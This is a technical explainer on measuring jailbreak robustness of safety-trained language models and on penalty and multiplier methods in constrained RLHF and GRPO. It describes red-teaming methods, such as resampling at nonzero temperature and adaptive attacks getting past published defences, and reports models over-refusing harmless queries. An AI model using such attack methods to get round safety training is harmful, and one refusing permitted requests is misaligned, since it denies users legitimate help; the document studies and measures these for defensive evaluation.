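Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B without a jailbreak, using 50 plainly worded harmful requests. When they sent each request once, the model refused them all, and none of the three judges counted a success. They then asked for 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The success rate was now 100% according to the judge that looked for refusal phrases, 80% according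 to the classifier and 50% according to the language model. The researchers put it at about 42% from their own informal reading.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both set the temperature to zero, so the model always chooses its most probable next token and repeating a prompt gives the same response. This makes results easier to reproduce, but the benchmarks would miss harmful responses that the model gives only occasionally.

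Penalty-based training makes harmful responses less likely without ruling them out, so repeated attempts can still succeed. Under a KL term, the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model can give, however high λ is. Suppose training cuts the chance of a harmful response to some request from 10% to 0.1%. A test with one attempt would show a hundredfold reduction, but an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

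The success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, about 63% of requests will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the single-attempt rate is also 1%, but it stays at 1% after 100 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the success chances of 100 requests spread out, while the average for a single attempt stayed almost flat except at the highest settings. Testers therefore have to measure the rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from one.

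Repeated attempts also increase the chance that a judge's error is counted as a successful jailbreak. If a model never gives a harmful response but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, 100 attempts give a reported success rate of 63%, assuming the errors are independent. A model that gives harmful responses 1% of the time would get the same score from a perfect judge. Only reading the flagged responses would distinguish the two cases. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues want researchers to distinguish clearly between single-attempt and many-attempt results and to check the many-attempt results by hand where possible.

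### What a few hundred prompts can show

A model that passes every jailbreak prompt in a test may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. With 120 prompts and a true rate of 2.5%, that chance is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 120 prompts can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2.5%.

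This upper limit is approximately 3/n, or 3% for the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and about 1% for the 313 in StrongREJECT. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

Success rates near the middle of the range are even less certain. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a rival method with a rate of 55% isn't clearly different. They found papers that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts, and they note that most papers report no intervals. Fifty prompts are enough to distinguish an attack that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails, but many comparisons between penalty methods concern differences of only a few percentage points.

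These intervals assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter. They don't account for errors by the judge, variation between training runs or attacks that the tester never tried.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

A tester can run a fixed list of jailbreak prompts on every model, which takes little compute and treats all models alike. But an attacker who has the list can try every prompt on it and others too, and the extra prompts can't lower the chance that at least one works for a given request. Apart from judge errors and sampling noise, the success rate on a fixed list is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Chao and colleagues make the same point about their tests of defences, which reused prompts that had worked on the undefended models.

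The bound can be loose even within one family of attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared different settings of the same attacks and found that the most successful setting failed on some prompts that other settings broke. Suppose, for example, that one setting works on prompts 1 to 30 out of 100, and another works on prompts 21 to 45. The better setting has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 45%.

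An adaptive test narrows the gap by adjusting the attack to the finished model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks could get past published defences against jailbreaks. The success rate measured in such a test is still only a lower bound, because a more skilled or more persistent attacker might do better. But a low rate after a serious effort is much stronger evidence of resistance than a low rate on an old list of jailbreak prompts.

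The type of attack used in a test can be especially important when a model has been trained against one family of attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model, R2D2, against a gradient-based attack, and it resisted that attack very well. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 also holds up fairly well against other attacks that try to make the model begin its response with the same words, but it remains vulnerable to one that uses a language model to rewrite the prompt.

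### Evidence for a claim of robustness

Testers should use attacks that were not used in training. They should hold back whole families of attacks, not just some prompts from a familiar family, and adapt at least one attack to the finished model. They should also give the same model the undisguised requests, with the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a success that came from asking 100 times may be mistaken for an effect of the disguise.

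The judge should differ from the cost model used in training, which the policy may have learned to fool, and from any judge that guided the attack, since the attack may have found harmless responses which that judge marks as harmful. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge and reading at least 100 responses for any new attack or defence. Testers of a new penalty method should read responses from the model both with and without the penalty, because the judge's error rate may differ between the two.

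Evaluators who report a low attack success rate should also show that the model is still useful. They can measure over-refusal with XSTest or a larger collection, and since this takes only one response per prompt, there is little reason to use a tiny sample. They should test general ability separately, because StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague or implausible answers. Training that only made a model less competent would therefore appear to make it safer.

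Giving different attacks equal budgets is harder. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one common gradient-based attack runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt with default settings. An attack that rewrites prompts with a language model might run its models about 60,000 times but get only 60 responses from the target. Matching such attacks on computing power can therefore leave them with different numbers of responses, and vice versa. A tester comparing defences can avoid much of this problem by giving the same attack the same budget against every model, including the baseline. Testing at several budgets shows whether a model stops an attack or only slows it down.

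Researchers should also report a confidence interval for each rate and repeat the training with several random seeds, since two runs of the same method can produce models of different robustness. They can then make a claim that others can check, such as "attack success rate below 3% after 100 attempts per request with two unseen families of attack", instead of "robust to jailbreaks". The claim applies only to the model as tested, and further fine-tuning can undo the robustness.

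None of the experiments described so far on Safe RLHF and its successors meets all these conditions. The automated attack by Zhao and colleagues comes closest, but it used a small sample and had no independent judge.

### Evidence for a claim of efficiency

Researchers often base efficiency claims on how long one successful training run took. That comparison is fair only if the methods end up equally safe and helpful. A method that stops after an hour with twice as many harmful responses as a slower method isn't necessarily faster, because the slower method might have reached the same rate of harmful responses in less than an hour. The tester should instead set a target, such as at most 5% harmful responses and a certain helpfulness score on unseen prompts, and measure how long each method takes to reach it.

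A method's total time should include every run it requires. SACPO's two steps took about an hour each, but the developer has to find λ by trial and error. Trying ten values with the same helpful policy takes about 11 hours of training, plus the time to evaluate the ten models. An adjustable multiplier also needs some tuning.

Labels can cost more than computing time, and a later method that uses the data or cost model that Dai and colleagues released avoids the expense of that annotation. The comparison should either include the cost of the labels for both methods or give both the same labels. It should also report elapsed time, since collecting labels can delay a project far more than an extra day of training.

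For methods applied when the model generates responses, total compute grows with the number of prompts. Suppose a fine-tuning run takes 100 GPU-hours and generating 1,000 responses takes one. Choosing the best of 20 responses adds 19 GPU-hours for every 1,000 prompts, not counting the compute needed to score them. Fine-tuning therefore uses less compute overall after about 5,300 prompts.

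## Whether a fixed penalty can replace the multiplier

When the multiplier λ is adjustable, it and the policy can oscillate instead of converging. Pandit and colleagues claim that Certifiable Safe-RLHF (CS-RLHF) avoids this by using a rectified penalty with a fixed weight κ. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong choice when a requirement is non-negotiable, and that developers should solve the constrained problem itself. The two groups mostly have different penalties in mind, so they disagree less than it seems. A model with only two possible responses can show the difference.

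### A model with two responses

Suppose a model can answer a request either unsafely, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or safely, with a reward and a cost of 0. If it answers unsafely with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p. If the average cost can't exceed a threshold d of 0.1, the best policy answers unsafely exactly 10% of the time.

A fixed linear penalty turns the objective into p − κ(p − 0.1), which is a straight line in p. If κ is below 1, the line rises, so the best policy is always unsafe. If κ is above 1, the line falls, so the best policy is never unsafe. At κ = 1, the line is flat, so every value of p, including 10%, is equally good.

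With a rectified penalty, the objective is p − κ · max(p − 0.1, 0). It rises with p up to p = 0.1, because no penalty applies in that range. Above 0.1 its slope is 1 − κ, which is negative for any κ above 1. The maximum is therefore at p = 0.1 for any such κ, whether it is 1.1 or 1,000.

A KL term makes the linear penalty less abrupt. If β is 0.1 and the reference model answers unsafely half the time, the exponential formula for the best policy gives a ratio of unsafe to safe answers of exp((1 − κ)/0.1). For p to be 10%, that ratio has to be 1/9, so κ must be 1 + 0.1 · ln 9, or about 1.22, which is the optimal multiplier λ*.

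| Weight κ | Linear, no KL term | Rectified, no KL term | Linear, with KL term | Rectified, with KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 10% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 1.22 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 10% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 20 | 0% | 10% | Almost 0% | 10% |

With the KL term, a linear penalty can meet the 10% limit exactly, but only if the developer finds the right weight, κ. A result between 9% and 11% requires κ to be between about 1.21 and 1.23. The rectified penalty gives 10% at any weight from 1.22 upwards. Below 1.22, the two penalties give the same policy because that policy is over the limit, where the rectified penalty applies in full.

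The KL term also changes the necessary weight. The reference model in this example is far over the limit, so staying close to it makes the constraint harder to meet and raises the necessary weight from 1 to 1.22. If the reference model were unsafe only 5% of the time, the necessary weight would be about 0.93.

### The exact-penalty theorem

The rectified penalty works in this example because of a general theorem, which *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proves for convex problems. J_R is again the expected reward minus the KL term, and J_C is the expected cost. The problem is convex if mixing two policies always gives a J_R at least as high as the weighted average of their J_R values, and a J_C no higher than the weighted average of their J_C values. This is true when training can choose any probability distribution over responses. The theorem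 also assumes that some policy has a J_C strictly below d.

Under these conditions, if κ is greater than λ*, the policies that maximise J_R − κ · max(J_C − d, 0) are exactly the ones that solve the constrained problem.

To prove it, let π* be a solution of the constrained problem. Because the problem is convex, π* also maximises J_R − λ*(J_C − d). The penalty term is zero at π*, so that maximum equals J_R(π*). Now take any policy π that is over the limit:

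J_R(π) − κ(J_C(π) − d) < J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ J_R(π*).

The first inequality holds because κ is larger than λ* and the excess cost is positive, and the second because π* gives the maximum. So every policy over the limit scores less than π*. Policies within the limit incur no penalty, so the best of them is the one with the highest J_R, which is the solution to the constrained problem.

If κ equals λ*, the first inequality is no longer strict and a policy over the limit can tie with π*. In the two-response model without a KL term, every policy that is unsafe between 10% and 100% of the time gets the same score at κ = 1. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has an earlier version of the theorem that allows κ to equal the largest multiplier, and this tie is a counterexample to it. A KL term prevents such ties because it makes the best policy unique.

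The theorem depends on the penalty's sharp corner at the threshold. If the penalty squares the excess instead, the objective p − κ · max(p − 0.1, 0)² peaks at p = 0.1 + 1/(2κ). The peak is at 20% when κ is 5 and 11% when κ is 50, and it stays above 10% for any finite κ. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) analyses a squared penalty, and its guarantees also require a known relationship between the weight and the optimal multiplier.

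A developer who fixes κ therefore still has to know something about λ*, namely a number that it does not exceed. One such number comes from any policy π_s whose average cost is below d. Since π* maximises J_R − λ*(J_C − d), its score is at least that of π_s, and rearranging gives

λ* ≤ [J_R(π*) − J_R(π_s)] / [d − J_C(π_s)].

In the two-response model without a KL term, the policy that is always safe gives a bound of (0.1 − 0)/0.1, or 1, which equals the true value. With the KL term, the same policy gives a bound of 1.33, while the true value is 1.22. But this calculation uses J_R(π*), which the developer doesn't know before training. If they know only that no reward exceeds 1, the bound is 10.7.

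The bound also grows as the threshold approaches the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. LARA's multiplier grew in the same way near the strictest threshold it could meet. A fixed weight that is large enough for one threshold may therefore be much too small for a stricter one.

In practice researchers tend to pick a weight that has worked before. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls the upper bound intractable to estimate and uses κ = 5, which worked across its tasks. Milosevic and colleagues use 30 and treat the weight as a setting that can follow a schedule. They tested their method, C3PO, on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, averaging over five random seeds. C3PO finished within the limit on six tasks, with final costs of 53.4 and 37.9 on the other two. PPO with an ordinary adjustable multiplier finished within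 the limit on four tasks, and a version with a damped multiplier did so on five. C3PO also holds the policy to a stricter limit that moves as training approaches the threshold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a fixed weight.

### What CS-RLHF's theorem guarantees

Pandit and colleagues prove a different theorem, which doesn't involve λ*. They state that if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and κ is at least R_max/ε, the policy that maximises the rectified objective has an average cost of at most d + ε and a reward at least as high as the constrained solution's.

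The constrained solution incurs no penalty, and the maximising policy scores at least as high even after its penalty is subtracted, so the maximising policy's reward can't be lower. This is partly because the theorem lets that policy exceed the limit slightly, which can increase its reward.

Pandit and colleagues argue for the claim about cost by contradiction. If the maximising policy exceeded the limit by more than ε, its score would be below R_max − κε, which is at most zero. But they say the constrained solution scores at least zero, so the policy that exceeded the limit can't have been the best.

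That last step assumes that the constrained solution's average reward isn't negative, which doesn't follow from the bound on rewards. Suppose R_max is 1, ε is 0.05, κ is 20 and d is 0.1, and the model has two possible responses. One has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0.10, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.18. Always giving the low-cost response meets the limit and scores −1. Always giving the high-cost response exceeds the limit by 0.08 and scores 1 − 20 · 0.08, or −0.6. The high-cost response scores higher even though its excess is above the theorem's bound of 0.05.

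The argument works if κ is at least 2R_max/ε, because the constrained solution can't score below −R_max. In the example, κ becomes 40 and the high-cost response scores −2.2. Adding a constant to make every reward positive doesn't avoid the doubling, because the largest reward would then be 2R_max.

With that correction, the theorem has an advantage over the exact-penalty theorem because it doesn't need convexity. It holds for whatever policies a neural network can represent, provided at least one meets the limit. A developer who can't tolerate any excess can lower the training threshold by ε, as long as some policy meets the lower threshold.

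The theorem leaves out the KL term, which Pandit and colleagues add to the objective afterwards. The constrained solution can then score as low as −R_max − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref), so κ has to be at least

(2R_max + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref)) / ε.

In the two-response model the extra term is only about 0.04, but it grows when the reference model rarely gives safe responses. The claim about reward also now applies to reward minus the KL term, so the trained model could be less helpful than the constrained solution.

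The theorem's guarantee weakens as rewards get larger. Pandit and colleagues trained with κ = 20 and list a clipping range of 50 for scores. If rewards can reach 50, the corrected theorem allows the average cost to exceed its limit by 5, which is no constraint on a cost that runs from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 would require κ = 2,000. Actual rewards are probably much smaller, but even with R_max at 5, the theorem allows the average cost to exceed the limit by 0.5. The researchers chose 20 after trying several values and call the choice "task-dependent", although they also say the method needs no hyperparameter tuning.

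The paper's list of settings gives the threshold as −0.4 and −0.5. Taken literally, these values would make the limit impossible to meet, because costs between 0 and 1 can't have a negative average. The penalty would never switch off, making it an ordinary linear penalty with a weight of 20. The minus signs are more likely notational, since the paper elsewhere treats 0.5 as the boundary of safety, and Dai and colleagues also write d with the opposite sign.

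Pandit and colleagues say that a Lagrangian approach can't offer this kind of guarantee, but a fixed linear penalty gives the same cap on harm. Under a linear penalty the constrained solution scores at least J_R(π*), since a policy within the limit never loses points. The best policy π̂ scores at least as much, so

κ(J_C(π̂) − d) ≤ J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*) ≤ 2R_max,

leaving out the KL term as the theorem does. The excess is therefore at most 2R_max/κ, as with the rectified penalty. The linear penalty loses the claim about reward. With a large κ in the two-response model, it produces a policy that is never unsafe and earns nothing, whereas the rectified penalty keeps the 0.1 that the limit allows. What rectification adds in theory is helpfulness, with no tighter limit on harm.

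All these results also describe the exact optimum, which training may not reach. If the final score is δ below the best possible score, the corrected bound on the excess becomes (2R_max + δ)/κ. Nobody can measure δ for a language model, and it may well grow with κ, because each unit of excess cost lowers the score by κ.

### Choosing among several responses

Pandit and colleagues extend their argument to best-of-N sampling, which LARA also uses. Their version returns the response with the highest r − κ · max(c − d, 0), where r and c are the response's reward and cost. They prove as a corollary that if at least one of the N responses has a cost of at most d, and κ is at least R_max/ε, the chosen response has a cost of at most d + ε. This guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so it covers jailbreak prompts, whereas the theorem about training covers only the average over the training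 prompts.

The proof again assumes that the safe candidate's reward isn't negative, which is risky here because the only safe candidate may be a refusal, and a reward model trained on helpfulness will tend to score refusals low. A weight of 2R_max/ε again solves the problem, and a linear score again works as well. If the chosen response beats a safe candidate on r − κc, its cost can exceed the safe candidate's by at most 2R_max/κ. LARA's selection rule would therefore have the same guarantee if its λ were at least 2R_max/ε, although Pandit and colleagues say that a fixed multiplier doesn't give such a guarantee.

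A developer can do without a penalty at this stage. The cost model has already scored every candidate, so the system can discard those that score above d, return the most helpful of the rest, and refuse if none are left. With this rule, the developer has no weight to choose, and the system never returns a candidate that scores above d.

As with LARA, none of these rules can supply a safe candidate when the model doesn't write one. If each response has an independent 50% chance of being safe, all ten candidates will be unsafe about once in 1,000 prompts. If a jailbreak prompt cuts the chance to 1%, all ten will be unsafe about 90% of the time, and the corollary doesn't cover the response the system returns in those cases.

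Generating more candidates also gives the model more chances to produce a harmful response whose harm the cost model underestimates. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that a larger N may not lead to the best response when the scores are imperfect. They suggest picking a candidate at random instead, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance.

### The case for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty, by which they mean a linear one, can fail altogether. Their argument rests on a small example, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, in which x is chosen between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit d. Here cos x can represent lost helpfulness and sin x harm. Since cos x falls as x rises, the solution is the largest x allowed, arcsin d. If d is 0.6, x is about 0.64, cos x is 0.8 and the optimal multiplier is 0.75.

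A linear penalty minimises cos x + κ sin x. This function is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one end. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and κ at x = π/2. If κ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where harm exceeds the limit. If κ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which removes all the harm but loses as much helpfulness as possible. No weight, including the optimal multiplier, puts the minimum at arcsin d.

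A rectified penalty does solve the problem. With d at 0.6, it minimises cos x + κ · max(sin x − 0.6, 0). There is no penalty up to the limit, so the lowest point in that range is at the limit itself, where the value is 0.8. Beyond the limit the curve is concave, so the only other possible minimum is at the far end, where the value is 0.4κ. Any κ above 2 therefore gives the right answer. In general κ has to exceed √((1 + d)/(1 − d)), so a κ above 3 is enough for all eight limits that Ramirez and colleagues tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

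Their impossibility result therefore covers only linear penalties. They exempt classical methods that penalise violations of a constraint rather than the constraint function itself. CS-RLHF uses a penalty of this kind.

The example also shows how a rectified penalty can fail when the problem isn't convex. A weight of 1 is above the optimal multiplier of 0.75, yet it gives the far end a value of 0.4, which is lower than the correct answer's 0.8. Even with a much larger weight, the far end still has a lower value than the points right next to it, so training that starts close enough will get stuck there.

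The adjustable multiplier also has trouble with this problem. Ramirez and colleagues report that ordinary updates either circle the solution or stop at one end of the range. They had to use damped updates, in which the multiplier responds directly to the current violation as well as to the accumulated total, and the method then found the right answer at every limit.

The example is less worrying for language models because a policy can mix responses, for example giving one 30% of the time and another 70%. If training could choose any such mixture, the problem would be convex. With a KL term, some linear weight would then meet any limit that leaves a little slack, as 1.22 does in the two-response model. A real network can't represent every mixture, so the difficulty may remain in a milder form.

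The second argument, that a linear weight takes many runs to tune, applies more directly. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They needed five more runs, seven in total, to get within one percentage point of the target, because they could not tell from a weight how many connections it would leave active.

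In another experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 values, from zero to 100, both as fixed linear weights and as learning rates for an adjustable multiplier. None of the fixed weights produced an average of 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight tried, 2.15, gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. The multiplier reached the target at 15 of the 20 learning rates, with an accuracy of 84%. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find a fixed weight that works between 1 and 2.15.

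Neither experiment used a rectified penalty. The multiplier in the classification task settled at 1.83, so the six larger values in the sweep might all have worked as rectified weights. The classification problem isn't convex, though, so the exact-penalty theorem doesn't guarantee that they would.

Their remaining argument is about accountability. Since the threshold has no effect under a fixed linear penalty, a developer can relax a safety requirement by lowering a weight, which looks like routine tuning. A rectified penalty keeps the threshold d in the objective, where others can see it and check the finished model against it. But lowering κ far enough still relaxes the limit, so a published threshold means little unless someone measures the trained model's cost.

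### What a fixed weight saves

Removing the multiplier saves very little computation. Ramirez and colleagues timed both approaches over five runs. The adjustable multiplier raised the median time from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) for the classification task and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) for the digits. Both differences are about the size of the variation between runs. The percentage increase should be smaller still for a language model, because updating λ takes a few arithmetic operations however large the model is. CS-RLHF still has to run a cost model and estimate cost advantages, which account for nearly all of the computation that a safety constraint adds.

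The number of training runs matters much more. A rectified weight should need fewer runs than a linear one, since the developer only has to find a value above λ* rather than one within a narrow range. The developer could start at 1 and double the weight until the model meets the limit, which takes five runs to reach 16. Starting with a very high weight could avoid those runs and in theory does no harm.

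In practice, a large fixed penalty can make training updates noisier and the policy too cautious, according to CSPO's analysis. CS-RLHF applies its cost update at full weight whenever the average cost of the current batch exceeds d, so chance variation between batches can trigger the penalty. If the two-response model is at its ideal point, unsafe 10% of the time, about 40% of 32-response batches will contain four or more unsafe responses and exceed the limit by chance. With κ at 20, the penalty then pushes the policy towards safety roughly eight times as hard, on average, as the reward pushes it the other way. The unsafe rate will settle well below 10%, giving up helpfulness that the limit allows. CS-RLHF also omits Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ, so its updates alternate between pure reward and reward plus 20 times the cost term.

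Safe RLHF averages the cost over many batches before updating λ. Doing the same before deciding whether to apply the penalty should reduce this effect. A smaller weight should also reduce it, but that brings back the problem of finding a weight that is still large enough.

An adjustable multiplier avoids that search, and one that never stops growing is often a sign that no policy can meet the limit. With a fixed weight, a model may end over the limit because the penalty was too small or because the limit was impossible to meet, and only another run with a larger weight can help show which. RePO's weight is a compromise, since it can rise but never fall. This removes the circling and most of the guesswork, but a few noisy batches can leave the weight permanently higher than necessary.

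## Safety penalties inside the reward: constrained GRPO and safe-completions

Safe RLHF and RePO both train the policy with PPO, which needs an extra model, called a critic, to predict future reward and cost after each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, simplifies training by removing the critic. However, the way GRPO processes scores can stop a safety penalty from having any effect.

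### Scores relative to a group

GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one and compares it with the others. If r_i is the score of response i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If four responses score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean score is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes every token of the last response more likely and every token of the first less likely. The KL term is a separate part of the objective.

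Adding the same number to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages, and neither does multiplying every score by the same positive number. Changing λ can therefore leave the advantages unchanged. Suppose the reward on a harmful request is 1 minus the harm of the response, and the penalty subtracts λ times the harm. The score is then 1 − (1 + λ) · harm, and four responses with harms of 0, 0, 1 and 1 have the same advantages whatever λ is.

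| λ | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, −3, −3 | −1 | 2 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 9 | 1, 1, −9, −9 | −4 | 5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

If the model is over its limit on harm, λ rises, the policy doesn't respond, and λ rises again.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found this problem when fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Han set two limits. At most 10% of the model's responses to harmful requests could be harmful, and it could refuse at most 10% of harmless requests. Each limit had its own multiplier, and the reward on harmful requests had the form above.

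With standard GRPO advantages, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, while the estimated harm during training stayed between 15% and 21%. Averaged over three training runs, 10.2% of responses to the test prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without limits. The limits didn't reduce harm in any of the three runs.

GRPO also provides no training signal when all the responses in a group get the same score. If a jailbreak prompt makes every response equally harmful, all the advantages are zero, however large λ is. Han therefore sampled four responses to each harmful prompt from the starting model and kept only the prompts that produced both harmful and harmless responses, which left 130 of 598 candidates. This filter excluded any attack that worked all four times from training.

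### Standardising reward and cost separately

The cancellation is complete only when the reward and the penalty measure the same thing. If the reward measures helpfulness instead, λ still affects the advantages, but by an amount that depends on how widely the two scores vary. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by standardising the reward and the cost separately before combining them:

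A_i = λ_R · z(R_i) − λ_C · z(C_i).

Here z(R_i) is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and z(C_i) is the same for cost. The weights λ_R and λ_C add up to one.

In this invented example, rewards run from 0 to 10, costs run from 0 to 1, and the two weights are equal.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Combined, then standardised | Standardised, then combined |
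|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful and harmless | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Helpful and harmless | 10 | 0 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Unhelpful and harmful | 0 | 1 | −1.09 | −1 |
| Helpful and harmful | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

When training combines the reward and cost scores before standardising them, it strongly encourages the helpful but harmful response, because the rewards vary ten times as much as the costs and so have ten times the influence. Standardising each score first gives it the influence that its weight implies.

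Girgis and colleagues also argue that combining the reward and constraints before normalizing lets a change in one multiplier alter the balance between the reward and the other constraints, because they all share one standard deviation. This can't happen within a single group, because every part of the score is divided by the same number. But each prompt's group has its own standard deviation, so changing a multiplier alters how much each prompt counts, which can shift the overall balance.

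When rewards and costs are standardised separately, the update no longer exactly follows the original objective, J_R − λ(J_C − d), as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. The influence of a harmful response also depends on how rare harmful responses are in its group. If one response in a group of eight has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, its standardised cost is 2.65. If four of the eight have a cost of 1, each has a standardised cost of only 1. This extra emphasis on rare harm may be desirable in safety training, but the developer didn't choose it through λ.

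Requiring the weights to add up to one would also bring the cancellation back in Han's setting. When the reward is 1 minus the harm, z(R) = −z(C), so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any such weights. Han drops the requirement and uses z(R) − λ · z(C), which gives advantages of 1 + λ for the harmless responses and −(1 + λ) for the harmful ones.

Girgis and colleagues tested their method on a simple grid game, simulated driving and school mathematics, but not on harmful requests. For driving, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the target of following each of three safety rules 99% of the time. In test scenes from real drives, it stayed on the drivable part of the road 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% when they combined the scores before standardising them, so both versions missed the target. In mathematics, they rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint.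 Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 73.1% when they combined the scores first. PPO with an adjustable multiplier did about as well at that size (89.1%) but worse with the two smaller models. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separate standardisation to robot arms, with a penalty for hitting obstacles.

### A biased scorer shifts the limit

Even if λ affects the policy, it can respond to a wrong score. Han's main scorer was Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model not trained for this task. Han asked it whether each response was harmful, was a refusal or was useful, and used the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers as scores.

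Such a scorer can rank responses well. Given a randomly chosen harmful response and a harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher 84% to 90% of the time. But a limit depends on the average score. For harmless requests, the scorer's average probability of refusal was 0.18, while a separate judge labelled only 2% of the responses as refusals, so the scorer overstated the refusal rate by 0.16.

The multiplier settles when the scorer's average equals the limit. If the scorer overstates the true rate by b and the limit is ε, this happens at a true rate of ε − b. With ε at 0.10 and b at 0.16, the true refusal rate would have to be −6%, so the multiplier can't settle. In Han's runs with separate standardisation, the refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 although the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests. The growing penalty on refusals worked against the limit on harm.

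The opposite bias can keep a limit from taking effect when it should. If a scorer understated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, the multiplier would stay at zero until the true rate passed 26%.

Han tested this with another scorer, a commercial model called Jev, by distorting its probabilities without changing their order. Raising them to the power 0.3 inflated them, turning 0.2 into about 0.62, and both multipliers rose to their maximum of 10 in all three runs. Cubing them turned 0.2 into 0.008, and both multipliers fell to zero. Harm on the test prompts averaged 7.1% with the inflated scores, 7.5% with the original ones and 12.2% with the cubed ones. The inflated scores did no damage in this case, but the outcome depended on the maximum allowed for λ instead of the limit.

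Any method that compares an average score with a threshold has the same weakness, whether the penalty weight is adjustable or fixed. The accuracy figures for Safe RLHF's cost model include how well it ranks pairs of responses, but ranking accuracy doesn't show whether the model's average score is right.

### The two-channel method

Han's remedy, two-channel constrained GRPO, uses the scorer's raw scores in the reward, because the reward is only used to rank responses to the same prompt. The penalty and the multiplier update use corrected scores. Han corrected the scores by having the judge label responses from an earlier training run, then fitting a curve that converts each raw score into a realistic probability. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to around 0.01.

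The curve never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal, so also using corrected scores in the reward would remove some of the differences between responses. With Jev as the scorer, using corrected scores everywhere gave 7.0% harm, compared with 5.7% when the reward kept the raw scores, but each setup was run only once.

The method also needs advantages that preserve λ. Han tried separate standardisation and a simpler alternative that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. These are the harm rates on the test prompts, averaged over three runs.

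| Advantages | No limits | Limits with raw scores | Limits with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | | 10.2% |
| Mean subtracted, no division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Reward and cost standardised separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Correcting the scores and preserving λ together nearly halved the harm rate of standard GRPO. Preserving λ with biased scores helped only a little, and correcting the scores didn't help while standardisation still cancelled λ. The middle row shows a larger drop, from 13.1% to 6.1%, but omitting the division had produced a weaker model to start from.

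The model with the lowest harm rate refused 4.0% of 100 harmless but risky-looking queries, compared with 1.3% for standard GRPO. On a wider set of 400 harmless queries, it refused at most 2%. Han also tried instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, without training it further. This cut the harm rate from 17.1% to 5.0%, but the model refused 25% of the 100 harmless queries. The main benefit of training was therefore to reduce harm without making the model refuse harmless queries far more often.

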